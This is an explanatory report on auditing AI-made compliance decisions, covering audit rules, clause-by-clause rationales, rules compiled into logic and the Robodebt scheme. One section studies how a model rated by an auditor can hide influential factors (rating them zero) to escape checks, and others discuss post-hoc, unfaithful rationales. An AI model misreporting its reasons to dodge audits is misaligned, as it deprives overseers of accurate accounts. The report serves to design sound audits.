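| Also the ability to query | Passes | Passes |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a plan, registered in advance, for choosing the model | Caught | Caught |

Prompts probably carry the same risk. A company can try 50 wordings of its policy prompt and keep the one that favours it, and the prompt it hands over will still be genuine.

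### How the audit rule changes what a model reports

Auditors can create a reason to hide things by the way they choose what to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse this as a game. A model makes a decision and rates how much each factor influenced it, from 0 to 1. The true influence Δ of a factor is the probability that replacing it changes the verdict. The auditor can afford to check only some factors. For each of those, she replaces the factor n times, records the share of verdicts that change, and penalises the model by the squared difference between that share and its rating p. The expected penalty for a checked factor is

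(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term penalizes a false rating. The second is noise from using only a few trials, and it remains even when the model's rating is honest. If a factor changes the verdict 40% of the time, three trials can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

An auditor who can run only a limited number of trials might naturally choose which factors to check with probability proportional to their ratings. Suppose a loan decision depends on income (Δ = 0.8) and postcode (Δ = 0.4), and the auditor can check one factor with three trials. The noise gives the model an expected loss of 0.053 if the auditor checks income and 0.080 if the auditor checks postcode. If the model rates both factors honestly, the auditor checks income two-thirds of the time and postcode one-third, so the model's expected loss is ⅔ × 0.053 + ⅓ × 0.080, or 0.062. If it rates postcode at 0, the auditor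 always checks income and the expected loss falls to 0.053. The table compares this rule with two others.

| Model's report | Checks follow the ratings | Each factor equally likely | 80% follow the ratings, 20% equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.8 and 0.4) | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Omits postcode (0.8 and 0) | 0.053 | 0.147 | 0.072 |
| Omits both (0 and 0) | 0 | 0.467 | 0.093 |

When the ratings don't affect the checks, the audited party can't avoid scrutiny by omitting a factor, so honest reporting is its best option. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any fixed chances of checking, as long as every factor has some chance of being checked. The zero in the first column depends on their assumption that a report naming no factors triggers no checks. A sensible auditor would find such a report suspicious, but the audited party would still benefit from omitting only the postcode.

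Reserving part of the budget for checks that ignore the ratings helps, but in this example omitting both factors remains the model's best option until the reserved share passes about 13%. Even at 20%, the model would gain very slightly by rating the postcode at 0.38 instead of 0.40. The incentive to understate ratings disappears only when every check ignores them.

To see how often this matters, the researchers calculated the best report for a purely self-interested agent, using influences measured on five language models and four sets of questions. When the auditor chose checks based on the ratings, the agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and set the rest to zero. It reported every factor truthfully when the auditor chose checks without using the ratings, and roughly 98% when the auditor used a tenth of the budget that way. A bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checked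 backfired, because the agent then exaggerated factors that had no effect.

Real language models responded much less consistently. Given a menu of reports with the expected reward printed beside each, they almost always chose omission under the first rule and honesty under the second. But the prompt told them to pick the highest number, so this mostly tests whether they follow instructions. When the prompt described only the audit rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they omitted more under the first rule. The results don't show that models in ordinary use hide factors to avoid audits. The incentive could matter more if a developer trained a model on such scores, or if staff who write rationales learned which words trigger a check.

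### Choices for the auditor

The auditor should list the factors in a case file before reading the rationale, then randomly choose which ones to test. If she also has to test the factors that rationales cite, she can reserve a fixed share of the budget for the randomly chosen ones and keep that selection secret.

Auditors should send queries through the channel customers use, where the law and the contract allow it. Sending some of the same cases through the official audit channel as well shows whether the organisation treats the auditor differently, once repeated runs have ruled out ordinary variation in the system's output.

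An auditor with the organisation's decision records can look for incoherent pairs without sending queries. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is an income below €50,000, she can search for applicants below that limit who got one and check what distinguished them. They may have qualified for a legitimate exception that the explanation left out.

She should also ask for the code, old versions of the model, and a record of the alternatives that the organisation tried and rejected. Chou and colleagues recommend judging a disputed decision by the version in use at the time, which stops an organisation from finding a more convenient model afterwards. For a new system, the auditor can ask the organisation to write down, before it sees any verdicts, how it will choose between versions. If it refuses any of this access, she should state in the audit report which kinds of manipulation the audit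 could not have detected.

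## Require reasoning that cites the rule clause by clause

A language model writing a free-form rationale can leave out parts of a policy. If the rationale never mentions an exception, an auditor can't tell whether the model ruled it out or missed it. An organisation can prevent this by requiring the model to go through the policy clause by clause, stating how it interprets each clause, the relevant facts and its finding. The model still makes the judgment, but a reader can dispute each step separately.

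Citing the rule clause by clause makes errors easier to find and tests easier to design, but it doesn't make a rationale faithful. Sadhu and colleagues found that a guard can cite the right rule without its verdict depending on that rule, and telling models to copy out the relevant clause first did not make them more accurate.

Judging compliance with a whole policy at once is hard even for people. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Human annotators agreed on policy compliance only 65 to 74% of the time. No automated evaluator did better than answering "compliant" every time, and the strongest judge model did worse when given the policy document. The paper recommends checking each clause against individual events in the record and setting apart the clauses that are open to interpretation.

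### A good and a bad rationale for the 90-day rule

Suppose the retention policy has three clauses. R1 requires the firm to delete personal data within 90 days. R2 counts copies in backups as kept data, and R3 lifts the limit while a court order requires the firm to keep the data. The firm collected the data on 1 January 2025, stopped needing it on 31 January and deleted it on 5 February 2026. A good rationale for "violation" could look like this:

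| Clause | Reading | Facts and source | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 90 days, but no starting day given, so check both collection and end of need | Collected 1 January 2025, need ended 31 January 2025, deleted 5 February 2026 (contract log, page 6) | Violated either way, at 400 or 370 days |
| R2 | Any copy the firm could restore counts | Backup log lists no copy after 5 February 2026 | Adds no days |
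| R3 | Needs an order in force that covers this data | Register of court orders lists none for the period | Exception does not apply |

A bad rationale can reach the same verdict and cite the same clauses:

| Clause | Reading | Facts and source | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The firm must not keep data for too long | The firm kept the data for 400 days | Violated |
| R2 | Firms must manage backups responsibly | The firm's record-keeping seems careless | Violated |
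| R3 | Exceptions are narrow | Nothing suggests that one applies | Exception does not apply |

The first row of the bad version replaces the limit with a vague duty, so the same wording would fit a limit of 500 days. The second turns a definition into an obligation and includes a finding of breach with no supporting fact. The third omits where anyone looked for a court order.

The good version could still be a post-hoc rationale, but it commits the system to a reading of the rule that an auditor can test. If the auditor changes the limit in R1 to 500 days, the first row and the verdict should both change. A limit of 380 days is a harder test. The firm kept the data for 400 days after collecting it but only 370 days after it stopped needing it, so if the model applies R1 as stated, its explanation should show that the verdict depends on which day the count starts.

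A fixed format also lets an auditor compare the same row across many cases. If the period starts at collection in 700 of 1,000 rationales and at the end of need in the other 300, the organisation is in effect applying two different rules. Finding that in free-form text would take far more reading, and many rationales might not mention the starting day.

### Specify the format in the prompt

The easiest way to get such a rationale is to ask for it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy prompt with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and borderline examples. The model reasons through the policy in one output channel, then gives its decision in another, in the format the developer specified. The decision can be a single digit or a record with the verdict, rule identifiers, a confidence level and a short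 rationale.

An auditor can therefore compare the model's reasoning trace, written before the verdict, with its rationale, written afterward. The guide tells developers to have the model decide first and then briefly justify the decision, so the rationale is post-hoc. If the trace counts the days from collection but the rationale relies on a forgotten backup, the auditor knows which cases to rerun.

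When content complies, however, the guide's sample format for citing rules returns an empty field, so the output doesn't show how the model interpreted any clause. A developer who wants a row for every clause has to ask for one.

OpenAI reports that the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 works best. It advises compressing longer policies and warns that each policy added to the prompt slightly lowers accuracy. Compressing a long policy means interpreting its rules before the model writes anything. The trace can cite the short version perfectly even when that version misstates the original, so an auditor needs to compare the two versions.

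OpenAI's published tests provide little evidence about the trace. In one, it gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking, but the test scored only verdicts. The safety metrics in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) measure how the models behave in chat, a use that OpenAI advises against.

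The training method doesn't show that the model reads the policy correctly either. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The company believes this taught the model to reason from the policy to the verdict, but a model that misreads the policy and still reaches the right verdict would get the same reward.

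### Teach the format with examples or rewards

A model may follow the requested format and still reason badly about the law. One remedy is to show it worked examples, but experts rarely write down their reasoning step by step, and paying them to do so is expensive. *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) used machine-written examples instead. According to *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026), strong reasoning models generate these traces for cases in a policy dataset. Developers can put the traces in a prompt as examples or use them to train another model.

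Both uses significantly improved the accuracy of open and commercial models and set new records on cases under the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The models also cited the right clauses more often. Their own reasoning drew heavily on the supplied traces, which Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi take as a sign that the traces influenced the decisions.

With this method, an auditor can score the cited clauses against an expert's list and read the examples that shaped the reasoning. Heavy use of an example shows that the model followed a pattern, but the auditor needs a test to show that the pattern affected the verdict. For a firm that kept data for 100 days, the auditor could replace an example that counts the days from collection with one that counts them from when the data was no longer needed, then see whether the verdict changes. A lawyer should review the examples before use, because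 a model wrote them and one misreading could spread to every case. If the organisation used the examples for training, it also has to keep them, because nobody can recover them from the finished model.

In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for addressing each rule. Australia's Modern Slavery Act requires companies to publish statements on slavery risks in their supply chains, and the researchers wanted to help people check these statements. Each of nine criteria has a short list of "key rules" drawn from the legal requirements. The criterion on remediation, for example, has two. If a company reports a case of slavery that it caused or contributed to, the statement should describe what it did to put things right. If it has found no case, it may describe what it would do.

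The model, CALLM, receives a sentence, its context and the key rules, and returns a yes or no with reasons. During training, a second model called CA-Judge scores the reasoning on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and fidelity to the key rules. The total reward is

reward = format + required tags + correct verdict + judge's score

where each term lies between 0 and 1. Under this formula, a wrong verdict with reasoning that the judge rates at 0.9 earns almost as much as a right verdict with reasoning rated at 0. Such a reward risks teaching the model to write convincingly, which is the pressure towards plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

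CALLM nevertheless became more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.639, compared with 0.559 for the same small model trained without the judge and 0.617 for GPT-4o with three worked examples. The judge's feedback helped most on remediation, where it raised the score from 0.397 to 0.570. It helped almost as much on the simple check of whether a statement is signed, where the score rose from 0.524 to 0.692. GPT-4o with examples was still better on five of the nine criteria, including remediation.

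The evidence on the quality of the reasons is weaker. CA-Judge gave CALLM's reasoning an average score of 0.74 and GPT-4o's 0.53, but CALLM was trained to score well with that judge. Five volunteers, three of whom had no prior knowledge of the subject, preferred CALLM's answers in 200 of 270 comparisons. Their preferences measure how convincing the answers were, not whether the reasons determined the verdicts.

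A clause-level rationale lets a reader catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, as one of the paper's success cases shows. In it, a company states that its compliance officers investigate violations of its code and can dismiss staff. CALLM correctly answers "yes" for remediation, but its reasoning treats this as the handling of existing slavery cases under the first key rule. The printed passage reports no such case, so only the second rule fits. CA-Judge missed the error and scored the reasoning at 0.9.

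In one failure case, a joint statement reports approval by the boards of three bus companies. CALLM accepts this without considering the special conditions for joint statements, which make the correct answer "no". A reader with the list of key rules can see which one is missing from the reasoning. The rationale also puts quotation marks around the words "The Board of Busways Pty Ltd", which do not appear in the printed excerpt. The excerpt is abridged, so the words may appear in the full statement, which an auditor could quickly search.

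Xu and colleagues accept that such reasoning may not reflect how the model decided. They present it as material for a human reviewer, who must check each rule and make the final decision. That limits how much work this saves, because the reviewer still has to read the company's statement.

### Cover every policy and name what is missing

A list of violated rules leaves out the rules the system judged satisfied, although wrongly judging a rule satisfied is often the more serious error. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that writes one overall analysis, then lists the identifiers of the violated rules, so a reader may be unable to tell which sentence concerns which rule. The DynaGuard prompt, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce in *SafePyramid*, can include an instruction to write a few sentences about each rule before the verdict.

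*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One that gives every policy its own block of reasoning. The model describes the input once. Then, for each policy, it explains what the policy covers without referring to the input, compares the input with the policy and gives a verdict. An auditor can therefore check how the model read the policy before looking at the facts. If the model writes in the retention block that the limit applies only to customer data, but the policy also covers staff data, the auditor can see the error even in a case where it didn't affect the verdict.

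Its training reward also separates good writing from correct verdicts more strictly than CALLM's. Another model rates the reasoning from 1 to 5, and a high rating can raise the reward for a correct verdict but can't reduce the penalty for a wrong one. During training, for each policy that the model chose to reason about, the researchers also generate a verdict without reasoning. Reasoning that turns a wrong verdict into a right one earns the highest reward, and reasoning that turns a right verdict into a wrong one gets the largest penalty.

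By the end of training, reasoning had changed about 23% of these verdicts from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because each comparison uses two separately generated answers. The figures suggest that writing the reasoning can affect the verdict, but not that the stated reading of the policy was responsible. Kazemi Rad and colleagues note that the custom policies in their test came from the same synthetic process as the training data, so results on real company policies may differ.

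Sometimes the problem is a missing fact or an incomplete document. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) presents PACE, a system that checks an organisation's written security policies against NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security requirements, or controls. Here the policies are the case and the controls are the rules. For each control, PACE retrieves relevant passages along with their document, section and page. A language model then decides whether the passages cover the control fully, partly or not at all. If coverage is incomplete, the model lists the missing elements and recommends what to add.

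For example, a document might require regular reviews of who can access a system without specifying who performs them or how often. A free-form rationale could describe this as "broadly compliant". PACE would record partial coverage and list the responsible person and the frequency as missing. An auditor can refute such a finding with one sentence from the organisation's documents, so it is much easier to check than a general impression.

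PACE reached F1 scores of 88.5% for one organisation and 82.3% for another on 1,007 controls, measured against labels that two security researchers agreed on. This difference is a reason to validate the system locally, which requires expert labels for at least a sample of controls.

PACE looks for missing elements only when it has judged coverage incomplete, so a wrong "fully covered" comes without the list that might have exposed the error. The researchers rated only 11 to 13% of controls as fully covered, so an auditor could feasibly check many of PACE's "fully covered" findings. An element that PACE reports as missing may also be in a passage that the search failed to retrieve. And because Saha and Shukla assess only documents, a firm whose policy promises to delete data within 90 days could be rated fully covered while keeping it for 400.

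### The cost of reasoning about every clause

Clause-by-clause reasoning takes time and computing power. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured both on the same hardware. The F1 scores below are for custom policies that were not in AdaGuard's training data.

| System | Output tokens per case | Seconds per case | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 116 | 2.6 | 86.6% |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 1,069 | 11.6 | 88.2% |
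| AdaGuard, choosing when to reason | 669 | 7.5 | 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 199 | 8.1 | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 570 | 22.1 | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 1,600 | 63.0 | 77.7% |

Reasoning about every policy used nine times as many tokens and improved AdaGuard's score by only 1.6 points. For gpt-oss-safeguard, high reasoning effort took almost eight times as long as low effort and was less accurate. A longer trace is therefore not evidence of a better verdict, and its main benefit to an organisation is that people can inspect it.

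Training can shorten the reasoning. On legal compliance questions, *Context Reasoner* (2025) reports average traces of about 600 tokens for its own models and 1,424 for OpenThinker-7B, a general reasoning model. Reasoning about fewer cases also saves computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content its Safety Reasoner examines, though in some recent launches safety reasoning still took up to 16% of all computing power. The classifiers give no rationale for the content they let through, so an auditor should sample it.

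AdaGuard's selective mode creates a similar gap within a single case. In the researchers' test on custom policies, the model wrote reasoning for about a third of the policies and gave only a verdict for those it classified as easy. It could be confidently wrong about those. An organisation can reduce the risk by requiring full reasoning for every refusal, for cases near a threshold and for a random sample of the rest. The system has to produce this reasoning when it makes the decision, because switching the reasoning on later can change the verdict, leaving the auditor with a detailed rationale for a decision the organisation never made.

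## Translate the rules into logic that can be read and run

A model that reasons through a policy clause by clause still decides the case itself, and the interpretation it writes down may not be the one it used. When the rules are compiled into a logical formula, the model only answers narrow questions and a program calculates the verdict from those answers. An auditor can therefore read the formula before any case arrives and know that the program will apply it as written.

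### From a playbook to a formula

PolicyGuard, Fujitsu's contract checker, has a rule about how non-disclosure agreements define confidential information. If everything said in a meeting is confidential, the listener can't tell what to protect. The company therefore objects to agreements that don't require the disclosing party to mark documents as confidential and confirm spoken disclosures in writing.

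A language model first splits the playbook into separate rules and writes each one in plain language. It then rewords each rule to cover equivalent terms, such as "legend" for "marking". Finally, it breaks the rule into conditions, joins them in a formula and writes a yes/no question for each condition. In shortened form, the result is:

flag if (W and not M) or (O and not C) or X

| Condition | Question about the agreement |
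|---|---|
| W | Does the definition include written information? |
| M | Must written information carry a confidentiality mark to qualify? |
| O | Does the definition include spoken or visual information? |
| C | Must someone put spoken information in writing for it to qualify? |
| X | Does the agreement waive marking altogether? |

Suppose a contract covers written and spoken information, requires marks on documents and never mentions written confirmation. The model answers yes to W, M and O, answers no to C and X, and cites the passages it relied on. The formula's first bracket is false because the contract requires marks. The second is true, so the program flags the contract. A lawyer who disagrees can dispute a single answer or the formula.

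The model added condition X while rewording the playbook's rule, because a waiver raises the same concern as a missing requirement. The addition is sensible, but it extends the company's policy, so a lawyer should approve it.

Malik and colleagues describe three disputed results that needed different remedies. In the first, a question about whether the agreement required marking included an unintended condition, "at the time of disclosure", so the team reworded only that question. In the second, the model's answers were right but the formula combined them too broadly, so the team simplified the formula. In the third, the rule worked as intended, but the lawyers accepted the clause in that contract and recorded an exception. These three problems would be hard to tell apart in a free-form rationale.

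PolicyGuard's automatic check on new rules tests only whether a rule can catch a violation. The developers rewrite a compliant passage so that it breaks the rule, then see whether the system flags it. A formula so broad that it also flags compliant contracts would pass this check.

### The 90-day rule with its exception

The retention rule has a limit and an exception for court orders. A first attempt at a formula might be:

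violation if (deletion date − start date > 90) and not E

where E means that a court order required the firm to keep the data. The model finds the dates and the program does the subtraction. This is safer than asking the model whether the firm kept the data for more than 90 days, which leaves the comparison to the model. PolicyGuard's rule on the deadline for written confirmation does ask such a question, namely whether the deadline is ten days or less. If the company changed the limit, it would have to change the question too.

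Treating the court order as a yes/no condition causes a less obvious problem. The policy lifts the limit *while* an order requires the firm to keep the data. Suppose an order was in force from day 80 to day 140:

| Reading of the exception | Deleted on day 145 | Deleted on day 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Any order lifts the limit for good | Compliant | Compliant |
| The count stops during the order | Compliant (85 days) | Violation (340 days) |
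| The limit applies again once the order ends | Violation (5 days late) | Violation (260 days late) |

The formula above follows the first reading, which nobody would defend for day 400. A lawyer has to choose between the other two.

Models often leave out time in this way. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an attempt to formalise four statements with a language model. Three of the results looked correct and ran without errors but were wrong, and the mistakes were found only while the paper was being written. One of the three omitted the period for which the rule applied.

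A limit of "three months" would add another ambiguity. Three months after 30 November would be 30 February, so a program has to round to the end of February or to 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a tool that can check whether a program's result depends on that choice.

### PolicyGuard's results

Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 playbook items for each of five real contracts, a total of 475 decisions. The company's legal and business reviewers produced or verified the correct answers. PolicyGuard and four prompting methods all used GPT-4.1. Each of the four prompts contained the guideline and the whole contract, and three also told the model to reason in steps or follow a scheme of legal reasoning.

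| Method | Accuracy | F1 on violations | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "compliant" every time | 86.5% | – | – |
| Direct prompting | 75.8% | 42.2% | 69.1% |
| Prompting with a legal reasoning scheme | 73.2% | 42.9% | 64.7% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 73.7% | 92.1% |

All four prompting methods were less accurate than answering "compliant" every time, because they flagged too much. Averaged over the contracts, 31% of direct prompting's flags were correct, compared with 68% of PolicyGuard's.

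The paper says that roughly 70% of the decisions were compliant, but the first row of the table implies 86.5%, because answering "compliant" every time is right in that share of cases. That leaves only 64 violations, five of them in one contract, where more than half of PolicyGuard's flags were wrong.

Some of the improvement came from clearer wording. Adding PolicyGuard's reworded rule to the direct prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, about halfway to PolicyGuard's 93.4%. An organisation could get this gain by rewriting its playbook, without any formulas.

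PolicyGuard was also more consistent than direct prompting. Over ten runs at temperature 0, the share of decisions it got right every time was 1.3 points below its single-run accuracy, compared with a drop of 7.0 points for direct prompting. The formula always gives the same result for the same answers, so only the answers can vary. PolicyGuard gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97.0% of decisions, but that verdict was wrong for about 23 of them (4.9% of all decisions), and replaying those cases would not reveal the errors. It gave the right verdict in all ten runs for the other 92.1%.

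Newer models narrowed the gap. On 40 playbook items and four of the contracts, the researchers gave the raw guidelines to Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool that works on a user's documents. With Opus 4.6, it reached an F1 score of 65.4%, compared with 70.8% for PolicyGuard with the older Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy was 85.0% for Cowork and 87.1% for PolicyGuard, a difference of about three decisions in 160. PolicyGuard scored higher with GPT-4.1, its main configuration, but models stronger than Opus 4.6 have since come out. An auditor would still benefit from a readable formula even if PolicyGuard lost its advantage in accuracy.

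### Airline fees, income tax and workplace conduct

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tests the same approach on four kinds of policy. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once into a logic program. For each case, another model filled in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from logical rules) produced the result. The ranges below cover four models that anyone can download.

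| Task | Accuracy with prompting | Accuracy with compiled rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline ticket and baggage cost | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Salary rules for basketball transfers | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The three larger models scored between 94% and 100% on airline fees, and the smallest scored 61%. Accuracy fell by at most three points when the researchers reworded the questions or added distractions. Each case took about 1,200 tokens, a tenth of what prompting used, because the model no longer had to read the whole policy.

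The weak result on tax probably comes from the translation. All four models scored exactly 31%, and their scores matched at each of three levels of difficulty. Four models are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes in reading the facts, but they all used the same compiled program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies have gaps. Errors in the official answers can explain little of the shortfall, since Xiao and Cai's correction to this benchmark changed 27 of its 300 tax answers.

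The prompting scores also need caution. Answers averaged 63 to 67 tokens on airline fees and 25 to 28 on tax, too short to write out the sums for several passengers' bags or a tax return. GPT-OSS-120B, the only one of the four models built to reason before answering, was by far the best at airline fees with prompting alone, and the token counts may omit its hidden reasoning. The comparison therefore shows mainly that compiled rules beat models that answer straight away. A fairer test would let every model write out its working before answering.

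A more thorough translation of tax rules worked much better. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code, with a separate function for each calculated box on a form. Their system ran the code on completed returns, found the boxes with wrong values and had the model rewrite only those functions. When GPT-6 wrote the code, the finished program got every box right on returns not used to develop it. Without compiled rules, GPT-6 completed 38% of returns correctly, or 66% when it could search the web. The percentages imply that the tests with and without compiled rules used slightly different numbers of returns, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

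Much of this success comes from the stronger model. Before any repairs, GPT-6's translation already scored 95% on the 2025 forms and 100% on the 2024 forms. Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes, because the tax authority has already turned the law into numbered steps.

Even a perfect score left part of the program untested. For 2024, the test returns used 98.6% of the boxes but only 73.1% of the branches, the alternative paths a program takes under different conditions. An error in an exception that no test taxpayer qualified for would not affect the score.

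Han and colleagues also had an AI system compare 50 functions, written by Claude Opus 5.5, with a reference program. The system proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Opus was wrong in six of those cases, and the reference program was wrong in the seventh because it used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 given in the instructions.

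### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar method, called Automated Reasoning checks, for testing whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure.

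The closest match in the research behind the product is a measure called soundness. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

In the test, the system made 1,689 decisions and wrongly approved 10 answers, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Soundness counts only wrong approvals as errors, so a system that rejected everything would score 100%. This system approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%), and 42.4% of all its decisions were correct.

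An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a rejection, since a person or a revised answer can deal with rejected cases. That is reasonable for a chatbot that must not promise refunds the airline won't pay. An auditor learns more from the share of approvals that were right, which was 94.4%. If the advertised 99% is based on soundness, buyers will find that fewer than 99 of 100 verdicts are right.

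The test used translations that nobody had checked. In a separate case study, reviewers spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The share of valid answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But only 18 of the test answers were invalid, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also seen some of the test cases while making corrections.

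The Ryanair translation contains a mistake typical of policies with exceptions. Under the policy, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later passage makes an exception for those denied boarding. The model turned these into two rules of equal standing, so they contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding, and the system reported the situation as impossible. It named both rules, so a reviewer could see what to fix.

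### A language built for exceptions

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) base Catala, a programming language for statutes, on default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception with higher priority applies. US tax law, for instance, exempts up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file together and meet certain conditions. In Catala, the second rule overrides the first instead of contradicting it, so a qualifying couple with a profit of $400,000 pays no tax on it.

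Lawyers and programmers write the code together and put the code for each paragraph beside the legal text, which makes it easier to spot paragraphs that have no code. This work takes time. Translating French housing benefits involved 106 pages of legal texts and 7,000 lines of code (Merigoux, 2022). The team spent 50 hours programming in pairs of one lawyer and one programmer, and another 120 hours on legal research and other tasks.

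Translating the law into new code can expose errors in existing programs. When Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules on French family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes researchers who rebuilt the housing benefit calculation from the law because they had no access to the official source code. They then interviewed the officials who write the housing rules and identified programming choices that had gone unnoticed.

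Catala programs can still contain ordinary bugs. *CUTECat* (2024) gives division by zero as an example and presents a tool that generates test cases for such bugs.

### Where the errors go

Compiled rules prevent errors in which a model reads a rule correctly but fails to apply it. Other errors remain, and auditors need to look for them elsewhere.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation as the main bottleneck when language models turn legal text into logic, and reports that models invented assumptions and left out constraints. A mistake in a translated rule affects every case the rule covers, whereas a model that judges each case afresh may misread the rule in only some of them.

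Errors can also arise when the model extracts facts from a case. Nair and colleagues' smallest model treated a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US route, which lowered the total from $2,314 to $2,249. In a tax case, the model copied $29,314 as $29,114, and the final result was off by $1,956. The calculation is correct for the facts supplied, so an auditor who checks only the program's steps will find nothing wrong.

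The program's record faithfully shows how it got from the answers to the verdict, but not how the model reached those answers. An email that calls the firm careless can't affect the formula, but it could affect whether the model counts a forgotten backup as kept data. The auditor can therefore add irrelevant cues, as in the tests of rationales, and see whether any individual answer changes.

Vague terms cause a third problem. One workplace rule in Nair and colleagues' test bans working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The smallest model misjudged a message reminding staff that using vape pens before meetings breaks the rules, because it reacted to the keywords and ignored that the writer was forbidding the conduct. Once the model has decided what the message means, the solver has almost nothing left to deduce. The same would happen with a rule that requires "reasonable" security measures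 if the only question were whether the measures were reasonable.

A formula can also omit facts that matter. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the system might accept the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has no condition for whether a note is genuine, the program treats a fake note the same as a genuine one.

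### Robodebt: a readable rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no language model, and anybody could understand its central calculation:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. From 2016, the government's software divided each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software calculated a debt.

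Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was $26,000, so the formula assigns her earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (an invented rate), the program would calculate an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $5,525, although she owes nothing.

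In 2019 Australia's Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt based on this averaging was invalid. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It also found that departmental lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

An auditor who compared the code with the department's business rule would have found that they matched exactly. A letter that said "your average income was $1,000 a fortnight" would also have been a faithful explanation of the debt. The error became visible only when somebody compared the formula with the statute. A readable formula makes that comparison easier, but it helps only if someone who knows the law makes the comparison and can stop the system.

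### Which policies to compile

The best rules to translate are those about amounts, dates, categories and listed exceptions that an organisation applies to many cases. Merigoux and colleagues suggest taxes, family benefits, pensions and fines. The NDA rules are less numerical, but most depend on whether a contract contains a particular provision, which a lawyer can usually determine by reading the contract.

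Rules about harm, intent or reasonableness gain much less from being translated into logic. Before translating a doubtful rule, an organisation can test it by having two experts separately answer the proposed questions on 50 old cases. If they often disagree, a formula would hide that disagreement behind a yes or no. When a policy contains both kinds of rule, as many do, the program can calculate the retention period while a person decides whether a safeguard was reasonable, and the record should show who made that decision.

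An ambiguous policy can still be worth compiling. In Nair and colleagues' airline test, the solver found more than one permissible answer in 94 of 300 cases, partly because the policy did not specify which of a passenger's bags was free. The researchers added a line to the program telling it to choose the cheapest result, and the airline can approve or change that line. A language model that returned a single price would have made such a choice without recording it.

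### Audit the translation

Comparing two translations is a good way to find hidden choices. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models translate ten EU provisions, including the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. They matched the conditions in each pair of translations and used a solver to list the cases where the verdicts differed. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. A model then turned selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

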